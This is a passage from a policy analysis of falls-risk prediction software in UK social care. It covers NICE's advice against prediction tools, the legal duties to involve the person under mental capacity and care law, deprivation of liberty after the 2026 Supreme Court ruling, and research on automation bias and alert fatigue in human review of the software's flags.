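GP records also miss falls. In *Development and Internal Validation of a Risk Prediction Model for Falls*, Dormosh, Schut and colleagues (2022) built a model from Dutch GP records. They searched the doctors' free-text notes for falls because earlier models built on such records had underestimated how common falls are. They found that 13.1% of people aged 65 or over had fallen within a year. That is less than half the usual estimate of about 30%, so even the notes probably left out many falls.

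The American care home figures raise the same doubt. If half of people over 80 fall in a year and the risk is steady, about 16% should fall in three months, but Thapa and colleagues had records of falls for only 5.5% of residents, most of whom were over 80. The residents may have been unusually fit, or staff may have missed or not recorded many falls.

Because the model is trained on recorded falls, it may give low scores to people whose falls nobody sees. Unseen falls also distort the test results, because the test counts a person who falls unseen as a false positive if they were flagged and as a correct prediction if they weren't. If 10 of the 158 people counted as wrongly flagged in the earlier example had really fallen, the true precision would be 16% rather than 10%.

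Missing inputs cause a related problem. Archer and colleagues followed the common practice of assuming that a person did not have a condition if the GP record did not mention it, so the model counts someone who avoids the doctor as healthy. In the Welsh data, 2.6% of people without a recorded body mass index had a fall or fracture in the hospital records, compared with 4.9% of everyone. Many of them were probably healthy people who seldom needed a GP, but their records contain too little information to identify those who were not.

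A model that performs well on average can also perform poorly for a particular group. Chen and colleagues point out that eFalls was unevenly calibrated in its original test, particularly for underweight and severely frail people, who are common in care homes. In their own data, 9.2% of people with a learning disability had a fall or fracture that took them to hospital, compared with 1.7% of other people. Learning disability is not one of the model's 75 inputs. Some of its inputs, such as mobility problems and a need for care, will partly make up for this, but a provider that supports people with learning disabilities should still ask for recall and calibration figures for that group alone.

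Once staff start acting on flags, later data become harder to interpret. *Impact of Predictive Modelling and Application of Preventative Measures*, a companion abstract by Heger, Windle and colleagues, describes how Cera used risk levels to prompt extra care tasks and care plan reviews. If such work prevented six of the 18 falls that the model correctly predicted, those six people would count as false positives. Measured precision would drop from 10% to 7% and measured recall from 61% to 51%, even though the model was as good as before and the care was better.

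If the supplier then retrains the model on the new data, it may rate people like those six as low-risk and stop flagging them. Staff would stop giving the extra help, and the falls could return. The data can also overstate risk, because staff who watch flagged people more closely will record more of their falls. To interpret later results, a supplier needs to know what staff did after each flag and whom they watched more closely.

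### NICE's advice against prediction tools

NICE published its current falls guideline, NG249, in April 2025. Recommendation 1.1.1 is "Do not use falls risk prediction tools to predict a person's risk of falling." It covers people aged 65 and over, and those aged 50 to 64 with a condition that raises their risk, such as Parkinson's disease. The advice is for social care practitioners and health professionals. NICE's previous guideline had the same rule for hospitals, and the committee extended it to every setting. NICE guidelines are not mandatory, but a care provider that ignores one should be able to explain why.

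In NICE's *Falls* (2025), the committee objected to the prediction tools because the evidence on them was of very low quality, their recall and specificity were not good enough, and some were impractical. The committee also thought that falls depend on too many things about the person and the surroundings for anyone to predict one "with any accuracy". It added that a tool can distract staff, because it sorts people into high and low risk without recommending anything that would help them.

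Most of the evidence on predicting falls came from paper checklists and short physical tests. NICE's *Evidence review C* (2024), a consultation draft, covered 34 studies of 15 such tools. The committee wanted a recall of about 70% and would accept a somewhat lower specificity, because people wrongly flagged as at risk would be assessed rather than treated straight away.

The separate draft on electronic records covered eleven studies, ten of which used machine learning or similar methods. NICE rated most of the evidence as low or very low quality, and eFalls was the only model from the UK. The committee found the results interesting but thought machine learning for this purpose was at an early stage and needed more research in UK services. It noted that eFalls had good discrimination but over-predicted falls, and that no listed threshold reached 70% for both recall and specificity.

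Archer and colleagues examined only thresholds between 10% and 25%, which a group of clinical users had chosen in advance. A threshold slightly below 10% might well have met both targets, because it would have raised the recall above 66% and reduced the specificity from 82%, but it would also have produced even more false flags.

The Bradford results show that GP records can separate people at higher and lower risk of falls fairly well, so the committee's claim that no one can predict falls with any accuracy goes too far if it refers to groups. The claim is much closer to the truth for an individual. Even with eFalls, about nine in ten people flagged at the 10% threshold had no hospital visit for a fall in the following year.

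The recommendation still stood in 2026. NICE's *Update information* (2025) lists one minor change, from May 2025, which clarified that people in hospital or residential care qualify for a comprehensive falls assessment without meeting any other criteria. This assessment checks a person's own risk factors, such as medicines, balance and eyesight. In May 2026 the guideline's overview (NICE, 2025) still gave April 2025 as the date of the last review, and NICE planned another only if new evidence seemed likely to change the advice. NICE has asked for research on how accurately wearable devices identify people at risk, so it has not ruled out prediction permanently.

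### Flags as a way to order reviews

Suppliers and providers can reply that a flag only helps staff decide whom to review first, and that the review then produces the practical measures that NICE says a score does not.

The earlier example partly supports this reply. About 10% of the flagged people fell within the week, compared with 1.4% of the unflagged. If the agency reviewed 176 people at random, it would reach about five of the 30 who were going to fall, whereas reviewing the 176 flagged people reaches 18. Poor calibration also matters less when the predictions are used only to order reviews, because that requires only a good ranking.

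NICE accepts something similar, which it calls case-finding. Staff use known facts, such as repeated falls, frailty or an unsteady walk, to pick out people who need a fuller assessment. GP practices in England have to use the electronic frailty index, or a similar tool, to search their records for people with moderate or severe frailty. They should offer those with severe frailty a falls assessment where appropriate. NICE says some professionals confuse case-finding with predicting falls, which is understandable because a program that looks for frail people and one that looks for likely fallers may well produce similar lists.

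The simpler frailty index does nearly as well as eFalls. In Bradford, it put 12% of people in its severe category, and they accounted for 43% of those who went to hospital with a fall or fracture. Used as a flag, that category therefore has a recall of 43%, with a specificity of 89%. At the same specificity, eFalls has a recall of 48%. A fair test of a falls model would check whether it beats what staff already know, but Cera's abstract includes no such comparison. An agency could try one by listing everyone who has fallen in the past year, then counting how many of the next month's falls happen to people on the list and how many happen to people the software flagged.

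The strongest case for prediction is for people at home who have not fallen yet. NICE recommends a comprehensive assessment for people at home only if they have fallen in the last year and meet another condition, such as frailty, an injury that needed treatment or a second fall. Anyone who has not fallen gets general health advice. Archer and colleagues call this kind of approach largely reactive, and they are right that a first fall can break a hip. A flag could bring a person at risk to a reviewer's attention before that fall, but the reviewer would still need enough time for people who have already fallen and meet NICE's criteria for an assessment.

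The reply is much weaker in a care home, because every resident should be offered the assessment anyway. The 86-year-old woman needs one whether her score is 4% or 40%. A flag might reasonably bring her next review forward if it reflects something new, such as worse sleep or a change of tablets, but a home could get much the same result by reviewing residents after any fall or new medicine. Residents without a flag still need a full assessment, since 12 of the 30 people who fell in the worked example had no flag.

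## Why a risk score should not change a care plan by itself

A risk flag can help a care home decide whom to review first. Changing a care plan because of the flag alone is a much bigger step, and the case against doing so depends on five claims.

1. A risk score gives neither the cause of the risk nor the remedy.
2. Common precautions against falls do harm of their own.
3. How much risk to accept for the sake of independence is for the person to decide. If she lacks the mental capacity to do so, someone must decide in her best interests.
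4. The law therefore requires councils and providers to involve her.
5. An automatic change repeats any mistake at every later visit.

Better software could weaken some of these claims, for instance by identifying causes more reliably. But the claim about who decides would still hold even if a model predicted every fall correctly.

### What a score leaves out

NICE recommends a comprehensive falls assessment that covers 16 items, including blood pressure, medicines, footwear, hearing and continence. Suppose three residents each have a 40% chance of falling this month. One has cataracts, another takes a tablet that makes her dizzy when she stands, and the third hurries to the toilet in loose slippers. Telling staff to walk with all three might prevent some falls, but it would not treat the cataracts, change the tablet or replace the slippers.

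Some products list the inputs that raised a person's score. A reviewer can start from this list, but an input can predict falls without causing them. People who use walking frames probably fall more often than people who don't, because they were already unsteady. A model may therefore raise the score of anyone who uses a frame, even though taking the frame away would make a fall more likely.

Knowing the cause still doesn't settle what to do about it. Let Δ*p* be the amount by which a precaution lowers the person's chance of falling, *F* the harm a fall would do her, and *C* what the precaution would cost her in freedom, comfort and strength. The precaution is worth having if

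Δ*p* × *F* > *C*.

A falls model estimates a person's chance of falling as things stand. If that chance is 40%, a precaution might reduce it by twenty percentage points or by two, and the score doesn't show which. The score also doesn't account for how much the person values walking alone.

### The harm that precautions can do

"Assist with all transfers", a common instruction in care plans, means that a care worker helps whenever the person moves from one surface to another, such as from a bed to a chair. Someone who gets up 12 times a day would need that help 360 times in a 30-day month. Each time, the person either uses their own legs less or waits for someone to come.

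NICE instead advises care home staff to reassure residents that they need not avoid getting up and moving around, and to give them a daily routine with regular chances to stand and walk. How much strength a person loses will depend on how staff carry out the instruction. She will lose little if a care worker stands close by and lets her lift herself, but a care worker in a hurry may pull her up. Waiting is also risky, because a person who urgently needs the toilet may get up alone and rush.

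Precautions can also reduce a person's confidence. If staff stop a woman every time she starts to stand up, she may decide that standing is dangerous and do it less. NICE suggests considering cognitive behavioural help for some people who still worry about falling after strength and balance exercises.

A bed sensor leaves a person free to move but intrudes on their privacy at night. Council staff and others raised concerns about this kind of intrusion in discussions that *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) summarises for the Social Care Institute for Excellence, a charity that advises on good practice. They also thought sensors could show when a person needs more support than they are getting. The discussions were informal, so they show what concerns people in the sector rather than how often sensors do harm.

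Many of the most useful responses to a falls risk, such as a medicines review, an exercise programme or a cataract operation, do not restrict the person. But they need a professional's time and the person's cooperation, whereas software can add a sensor, an escort or an hourly check to a care plan with a single line of text. A program that must respond to a high score by editing the care plan will therefore tend to add monitoring and restrictions.

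### Who decides how much risk to take

Two women with the same score may reasonably want different care. One broke her hip last year and would gladly have someone beside her on every walk, while the other would rather risk a fall than give up going out alone.

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, staff must start by assuming that an adult can make her own decisions. They must give her all practicable help before they conclude that she cannot, and an unwise decision doesn't prove that she lacks capacity. She lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. A high falls score is not evidence of this. Someone who can no longer manage her bank account may still be able to decide whether she wants a sensor under her mattress.

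If she has capacity and refuses a precaution, staff cannot impose it. They can explain the risk, offer an alternative and record what she said. Her right to refuse does not mean the home must provide whatever she asks for. The home must still do what it reasonably can to keep her safe, such as clearing the path she uses.

If she lacks capacity, someone must decide in her best interests. This may be an attorney she appointed earlier, but for everyday care it is often the staff. They have to consider her past and present wishes, involve her as far as possible, consult people close to her where practicable, and ask whether something less restrictive would do. The safest option may not be in her best interests if it takes away something she has always valued.

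The Act also protects care workers from liability for giving care without consent if they have taken reasonable steps to establish that the person lacks capacity and reasonably believe the care is in the person's best interests. For restraint, which includes restricting someone's movement even if the person does not resist, care workers must also reasonably believe that it is necessary to prevent harm, and it must be proportionate. Care workers often base these beliefs on the care plan, trusting that a colleague has thought the matter through, but no colleague has done so if software wrote the entry overnight.

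### Duties to involve the person

Councils in England must follow the Care Act 2014 when they make or change a care and support plan. They must start by assuming that the person is best placed to judge her own well-being. They must also have regard to the need to consider all her circumstances and to keep any restriction to the minimum necessary. When a council revises the plan, it must involve her, any carer she has and anyone else she asks it to involve. If her circumstances change and the council proposes to meet her needs differently, it must take all reasonable steps to reach agreement with her.

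According to the Act's explanatory notes, the plan must stay accurate and up to date about the person's needs and the outcomes she wants. A council that learned of a serious new risk and did nothing could therefore also be at fault.

The provider's care plan comes under a different set of rules, the Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014. Regulation 9 requires care to be appropriate, meet the person's needs and reflect her preferences. The provider must assess those needs and preferences with her, and help her understand the risks and benefits of her choices and take part in decisions as fully as possible. Regulation 11 allows care only with her consent or, if she lacks capacity to give it, under the Mental Capacity Act. Both regulations also protect people who pay for their own care.

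Neither regulation mentions software, and an automatic care plan entry would not always lead to care without consent. A care worker who reads "assist with all transfers" can still ask, "Would you like a hand up?" and accept the answer. But a sensor keeps working even if nobody has asked the person for consent.

The other UK nations have similar duties:

- **Wales** shares the Mental Capacity Act. The part of the Social Services and Well-being (Wales) Act 2014 on *Meeting needs* (2016) requires a council to involve the adult whenever it prepares, reviews or revises a plan.
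- **Scotland** has the Adults with Incapacity (Scotland) Act 2000, under which an intervention must benefit the adult, restrict her as little as possible and take account of her wishes. The Social Care (Self-directed Support) (Scotland) Act 2013 requires councils to involve people in planning their support.
- **Northern Ireland** has the Mental Capacity Act (Northern Ireland) 2016, which is only partly in force. The parts in force include its rules on deprivation of liberty.

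### When a precaution becomes a deprivation of liberty

Some restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights. If a resident lacks capacity, a care home in England or Wales must ask the council to authorise any deprivation of her liberty under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards (DoLS). For someone living in her own home or in supported living, a court must authorise it.

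In 2014, the UK Supreme Court held in *Cheshire West* that a person who could not consent was deprived of her liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. On 2 June 2026, the court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) overruled that decision for the whole UK. Staff and courts must now weigh the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and the way staff apply them, and no single factor is decisive. A person who lacks legal capacity can also give "valid consent" if she is aware of her living arrangements and able to show whether she is happy with them. If there is serious doubt about her feelings, nobody should infer that she consents.

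Under the new test, a bed sensor alone is very unlikely to deprive anyone of liberty. *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) reports that the court regarded even locking a care home's doors as a fairly limited restriction when the purpose is to stop residents who cannot look after themselves from wandering into the street. In a person's own home, restrictions would have to be more severe to count as a deprivation of liberty, such as a combination of restraint, medication and seclusion.

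Similar restrictions have since led to different rulings. The law firm Mills & Reeve's *Post-AGNI Decision* (2026) describes 18-year-old twin sisters who had one-to-one supervision, locked external doors and movement sensors to detect seizures. The court found no deprivation of liberty, partly because neither sister appeared to object and the placement was as much like a home as possible. Another law firm's review, Weightmans' *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026), summarises a July case in which a judge found that a young woman in supported living clearly was deprived of her liberty. She also lived behind locked doors and could not go out without support, and the evidence about what she wanted was unclear.

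Whether a person objects to their care now matters a great deal in deciding whether they are being deprived of their liberty. The Department of Health and Social Care's guidance on the ruling, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), treats attempts to leave and pushing staff away as possible signs of objection. If staff watched a woman constantly and turned her back whenever she set off for the garden, despite her protests, the care home would come much closer to depriving her of her liberty. The guidance also warns that sedation can hide an objection. If a bed sensor shows that she has stopped getting up at night, she may be content or too drowsy to try.

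Kelly and colleagues explain that as restrictions become more intrusive, it matters whether staff imposed them in response to a greater need for protection. Software might add precautions one at a time, such as a sensor in March, an escort in April and hourly checks in May. Unless somebody considers all three together, the home may not realise that it should apply for an authorisation.

Even experts can make mistakes if they rely on records. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the 'necessary element' of coercion* (2026) describes a September hearing about a care home resident, TW, who had repeatedly objected to living there. A very experienced council assessor had concluded that TW was not deprived of her liberty, but had been unable to engage with her. The council's social worker supplied facts the assessor had not known, and the council no longer took a side.

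The law remained unsettled in late 2026. The department expected far fewer DoLS authorisations in the long term but advised caution in the meantime, with councils reviewing borderline cases. Three charities that took part in the Supreme Court case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. Mondaq's *The Government’s AGNI Response* reports that the government promised more guidance in the autumn but had announced no plans to change the law in response. The Liberty Protection Safeguards, which Parliament approved in 2019 to replace DoLS, are not yet in force, and the government said in *Improved safeguarding and protections for vulnerable people* that it would consult on them in 2026. Northern Ireland's health department issued its own advice,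 *Interim Guidance for Practitioners in relation to Deprivation of Liberty* (2026), while Scotland has no equivalent of DoLS.

With fewer authorisations, fewer people will have an outsider checking the restrictions on them, so ordinary reviews of their care become more important. In the twins' case, the court decided that existing duties, including care planning, review and advocacy, could protect them adequately. Somerset Council has told local providers to keep choosing the least restrictive option and recording the person's wishes. If software changes care plans by itself, people who have lost the outside check may lose ordinary reviews too.

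### How one wrong entry spreads

A care worker who takes a client's arm when the client neither needs nor wants help has made one mistake. If software adds that help to the care plan of a client who has four home visits a day, staff will repeat the mistake 120 times in 30 days.

The entry can also lead staff to write notes that seem to support it. After each visit, they record that they helped her to stand. If the model counts a need for help as a sign of risk, her next score will be higher. A social worker who reads those notes before the yearly council review may conclude that she can no longer live alone.

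Software can make the same mistake for many people at once. If an update causes it to misread the code for a common medicine, 40 residents may have their care plans wrongly changed by the morning. A tired manager can also make a bad change, but is unlikely to make that many in one night.

### One flag handled in two ways

Mrs Pryce, an invented example, is 84 and lives in a care home. She walks with a stick, has the capacity to make decisions about her care, and goes out to the garden alone after lunch. One Monday afternoon, software flags her as at high risk of falling this month.

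If the software acts, it adds a bed sensor and "assist with all transfers" to Mrs Pryce's care plan at six that evening. At two in the morning the sensor goes off, and a care worker finds her swaying beside the bed and steadies her. The change may well have prevented a fall, but nobody asks why she was swaying, because the plan already contains a response to the flag.

By Friday Mrs Pryce has missed the garden twice because no one was free after lunch to help her out of her chair. In the second week she stops asking, and staff write "declined garden" in her notes. She is still drowsy every morning. In the third week she gets tired of waiting for help, goes to the toilet alone and has to grab the basin to stay upright. At the end of the month, the manager reads four weeks of notes about staff helping Mrs Pryce to stand, decides that she must need the help and leaves the plan as it is.

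If the software only suggests, it sends a senior care worker a review task for the same evening. She checks the medicines record and sees that Mrs Pryce began taking a sedative for poor sleep last week. Mrs Pryce says she feels "woolly" until about eleven and unsteady at night, but fine by lunchtime. She wants to keep walking to the garden. They agree that staff will help her at night and in the mornings while she takes the tablets. She also accepts a bed sensor for two weeks, because she might forget to ring the bell.

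The senior care worker cannot change the prescription, so she phones the GP surgery on Tuesday morning. NICE advises reviewing medicines of this kind, discussing their risks with the person and planning withdrawal where appropriate. The GP lowers the dose on Thursday and stops the tablets the following week. Mrs Pryce sleeps badly for a few nights but becomes more clear-headed. The sensor goes back in the cupboard after two weeks, as agreed. By the end of the month she has been to the garden on 26 days, knowing she could still fall there.

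Mrs Pryce has a bed sensor in both versions, but she agreed to it only in the second, where it also had a purpose and an end date. The review takes perhaps 90 minutes of staff time, including the phone call and follow-up. If she gets up 12 times a day and each assisted transfer takes three minutes, following the automatic instruction takes 18 hours over the month.

### Slow staff, dangerous delays and harmless changes

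In practice, another reviewer might overlook the sedative, or add "assist with all transfers" herself because she is afraid of being blamed for a fall. Two reviewers might reach different decisions from the same notes. Software would at least treat the same information the same way every time, and a good model may well be better than staff at ranking people by risk.

Staff review a fall-risk score to find out why the person might fall and what she wants, which the score does not show. Review is therefore useful even if staff predict falls no better than the software. If a home's reviewers never ask about these things, keeping the decision with staff does her little good. The home then needs better reviews, because letting the software decide would not fix this.

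Delay is a more serious objection. Suppose 1,000 people have just started a medicine that makes them unsteady, and 30 of them will fall on the first day. If immediate precautions would prevent a third of those falls, waiting a day means 10 preventable falls, and some of those people may be badly hurt. But imposing the precautions at once would also restrict the 970 people who were not going to fall that day.

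A home can avoid much of this delay without automatic changes. The software can send the flag straight to the care worker on shift, who can offer Mrs Pryce an arm to the bathroom that evening while her care plan stays as it is. A resident can also decide in advance. Mrs Pryce might agree that the software may switch on her bed sensor for a week whenever she starts a new sedative. The software would then be carrying out her decision, as long as she still agrees and can have the sensor switched off. Agreeing to "whatever the software recommends" would be far too vague.

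Some changes are harmless, but it is hard to tell which ones without knowing the person. "Offer a drink every two hours" seems sensible for almost any older resident, yet it could harm someone whose doctor has limited her fluids because of heart failure. Adding safe but unnecessary lines can also be a problem, because staff may stop reading a care plan that keeps getting longer.

Software can safely create a review task, attach records of recent falls and medicine changes, or bring a review forward, because none of these steps changes the person's care.

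### Why a low score should not reduce support

Withdrawing help automatically can cause harm, even though it gives people more freedom, because a low risk score may be the result of the help. Suppose 100 people have someone to walk with them, and five fall in a month. Without that help, 20 would fall. If software withdrew it because of their low scores, 15 more people would fall each month.

A person may also have a low score because their falls went unrecorded. And help may do more than prevent falls, since a care worker who walks with someone to the kitchen may notice that they have stopped eating.

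Mistakes of this kind are hard to spot. Someone who gets an unwanted check at two in the morning will probably complain, but a missing check may go unnoticed until someone is injured. Councils and providers also save money when support falls, so they have less reason to question a low score than a high one. The people in Lacey's discussions said technology should help match support to the person's needs, which sometimes means providing more. If a low score suggests that someone has too much help, staff can discuss it with them, try a small reduction for a week or two if they agree, and ask how it went.

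## How human review fails

Human review protects someone like Mrs Pryce only if the reviewer corrects the software's bad suggestions and accepts most of its good ones. Reviewers get both wrong. A manager may approve an unnecessary escort because the software recommends it, then dismiss a valid warning because the last dozen were false alarms.

### Following a wrong suggestion

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the computer gave no warning.

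PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes an error of commission in a hospital. A patient was due to receive 300 mg of Dilantin, an epilepsy medicine, but the screen on the drug cabinet showed diltiazem, which lowers blood pressure and slows the heart. The nurse noticed the screen didn't match the medication record but assumed the screen was right. Staff found the mistake the next morning, when the patient's blood pressure and heart rate had dropped significantly. The nurse already had the correct information, so more information might not have helped.

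Researchers knew about this problem long before generative AI. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. It noted that most studies found clinicians performed better overall with decision-support software, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce.

Wrong suggestions can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a rating they believed a new AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced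 radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the figures can't be used to predict error rates with a real product, but they show long experience gives only partial protection.

AI can mislead nurses too. In 2025, Morey, Rayo and Woods published an experiment in which participants judged how likely remotely monitored patients were to need urgent care. According to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, the participants were 450 nursing students and only 12 licensed nurses. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that they did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than with no AI, but 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Performance was measured by how well participants' concern separated emergencies from other cases, so a drop of more than 100% implies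 that they were more concerned about the non-emergencies than the emergencies.

Another experiment asked 223 doctors and nurses to identify wounds with moisture-damaged skin. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, reports that correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about ten, while wrong advice reduced accuracy. A 2025 paper on the same task, *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, suggests that staff with little relevant training, experience or confidence may gain most from AI but are also more likely to accept its mistakes. In care homes, both effects could therefore be strongest among the newest staff.

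### Explanations that persuade

The reasons that suppliers often show to help reviewers assess a suggestion can make a wrong suggestion more convincing. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

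Digital Health Insights describes an experiment on skin conditions in which people without clinical training responded more evenly. Explanations written by a language model improved their accuracy by 13.4% when the AI's diagnosis was right and reduced it by 21.1% when it was wrong. If those figures held for a falls tool, explanations would help on average as long as the tool was right more than about 61% of the time, though the people it was wrong about would still be worse off.

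### Relying on the absence of a flag

Staff are less likely to notice when the software misses someone, because they receive no message to check. In the earlier home care agency example, 30 of 1,000 clients fell in a week and the software failed to flag 12 of them. Suppose a care worker sees one of those 12 clients holding on to furniture as she crosses a room. The worker might report it, or might assume that the software has already taken the client's walking into account.

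*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, an article on automated decisions in healthcare, describes a study in which some mammogram readers mistakenly treated the absence of a computer prompt as reassurance when an image was ambiguous, and did not call the patient back. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. This is worrying for falls prediction, because most people have no flag in any given week.

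### Anchoring on the score

A score can also affect a reviewer who is trying to make up her own mind. Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to the first number one sees. Suppose a manager who knows a resident well would have put the resident's chance of falling this month at 15%. If she sees the software's score of 40% first, she may lower it to 30% and believe she has disagreed with the software, although her estimate is twice what it would have been without it.

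The score can also change how the reviewer weighs risk against other considerations. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated decisions about bail and sentencing. Those who saw a risk score gave risk relatively more weight. A reviewer who opens Mrs Pryce's record and sees "high risk of falling" at the top may likewise think about sensors and escorts before she thinks about the garden. The reviewer could examine the evidence for the score carefully and still give too little weight to what Mrs Pryce wants.

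### Ignoring a sound suggestion

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to flags and alarms when many of them prove to be false or need no action. It is partly a sensible response. If only 10% of flagged people fall within the week, as in the agency example, there is a 35% chance that none of the first 10 people a manager reviews will fall, and a 12% chance that none of the first 20 will. When her review does prevent a fall, she cannot tell that the flag was right. She may therefore spend less time on each flag, including those for people who are about to fall.

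A more accurate model doesn't necessarily solve this. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, an October 2026 review of AI in nursing, reports that technically accurate tools failed to help when they disrupted nurses' work or added to alert fatigue. Alert fatigue and automation bias can also occur together. A manager who has stopped reading flags may still assume that residents without a flag are safe.

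Staff may also reject good advice after seeing the software make a mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises experiments in which people preferred human judgement even after clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. People relied on it less when they saw it repeat a mistake, and some knowingly gave up accuracy for a little control over the result. In a care home, staff will remember a resident who broke her hip after the software failed to flag her more readily than the residents whose flags led to a useful medicines review.

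De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias involves tasks such as diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists. Research on algorithm aversion mostly involves forecasts, where even the best possible model will sometimes be wrong. A falls-risk score is a forecast, so the mammogram and wound experiments may exaggerate how readily staff would follow such a score, and they provide little evidence of how often staff would wrongly reject it.

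### Skill, time and authority

Staff who rely on the software can lose the skill they need to review its suggestions. A senior care worker learns to recognise an unsteady resident by watching people walk, reading notes and finding out later whether she was right. She gets less of this practice if she relies on the software's flags, and a colleague who starts after the software arrives may never get much. Participants in the discussions Lacey summarises were particularly concerned about students and newly qualified staff who use AI before they have learned to record and analyse information themselves.

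Green describes a related problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation. Organisations usually buy software because it does some part of a job better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it. Judging whether a prediction of 40% is right can be harder than making a prediction from scratch, because the reviewer has to understand both the person and the model.

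Even a skilled reviewer needs time to check each flag. At ten minutes each, the 176 weekly flags in the agency example would take 29 hours. A manager with only six hours could give each flag two minutes, which is barely enough to open the record. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that clinicians are least likely to catch errors at the end of a shift and when the system has usually been reliable.

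Reviewers also need the authority to disagree. If a care worker can accept a proposed precaution, such as a sensor, herself but needs a manager's approval to reject it, accepting will be quicker even when she has doubts. Fear of blame also encourages her to accept, since an unnecessary sensor is unlikely to get anyone into trouble.

### When review improves accuracy

Whether review makes the software's output more accurate depends on how often the reviewer corrects it and how often she spoils it. Let *a* be the probability that the software is right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its correct outputs that she changes to wrong ones. Then

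accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Suppose the software is 83% accurate and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors. In 1,000 cases, the software makes 170 errors and the reviewer corrects 68. If she also wrongly changes 5% of the 830 correct outputs, about 42, accuracy rises to about 85.6%. If she wrongly changes 10%, or 83, accuracy falls to 81.5%, lower than the software would achieve without her.

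Review improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *as*, which is the same as

*c* / *s* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

With 83% accuracy, the right-hand side is about 4.9, so the reviewer must be nearly five times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. The table shows the results for other levels of accuracy if she still corrects 40% of errors.

| Software accuracy | After review, if she spoils 1% | If she spoils 5% | If she spoils 10% | Most she can spoil without lowering accuracy |
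|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81.3% | 78.5% | 75.0% | 17% |
| 83% | 89.0% | 85.7% | 81.5% | 8% |
| 97% | 97.2% | 93.4% | 88.5% | 1% |

If a tool really is 97% accurate, as NHS England claims for Cera's, even a careful reviewer will probably make it less accurate.

A reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad will not be more accurate than both the software and her own unaided judgement. In Tajima's model, the software is right with probability *a*, and the reviewer follows it with the same probability, *R*, whether it is right or wrong. When she doesn't follow it, she is right with probability *p*. The combined accuracy is then *Ra* + (1 − *R*)*p*, which always lies between *a* and *p*. If the software is 83% accurate, her own judgement is 70% accurate and she follows the software 80% of the time, the combined accuracy is 80.4%.

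People seem to find it hard to adjust how much they rely on software to how accurate it is. Tajima cites an experiment in which members of the public used software to predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. They agreed with the software about 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate, and 82% of the time when told it was 95% accurate. Falls prevention is a very different task, but a care worker has even less chance to learn how reliable a falls tool is, because she may wait weeks to find out whether a prediction was right.

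### What experiments on people and AI have found

Reviews of many experiments suggest that people usually do better with AI's help, but that adding a person often makes the AI's results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by how much results vary from person to person. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger when the task was to choose between set options (*g* = −0.27).

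The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a manager does when software flags a falls risk.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which software identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone managed 55%, and people using the software reached 69%. When the task was identifying birds, the software was again 73% accurate, but people alone reached 81% and people using the software reached 90%. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 63% of the software's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are probably also better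 at judging when to trust the software.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update that covers generative AI, found much the same across 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents carried out the search and analysis, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The update excluded simple predictive models, so it is more relevant to tools that summarise or draft text than to a falls-risk score.

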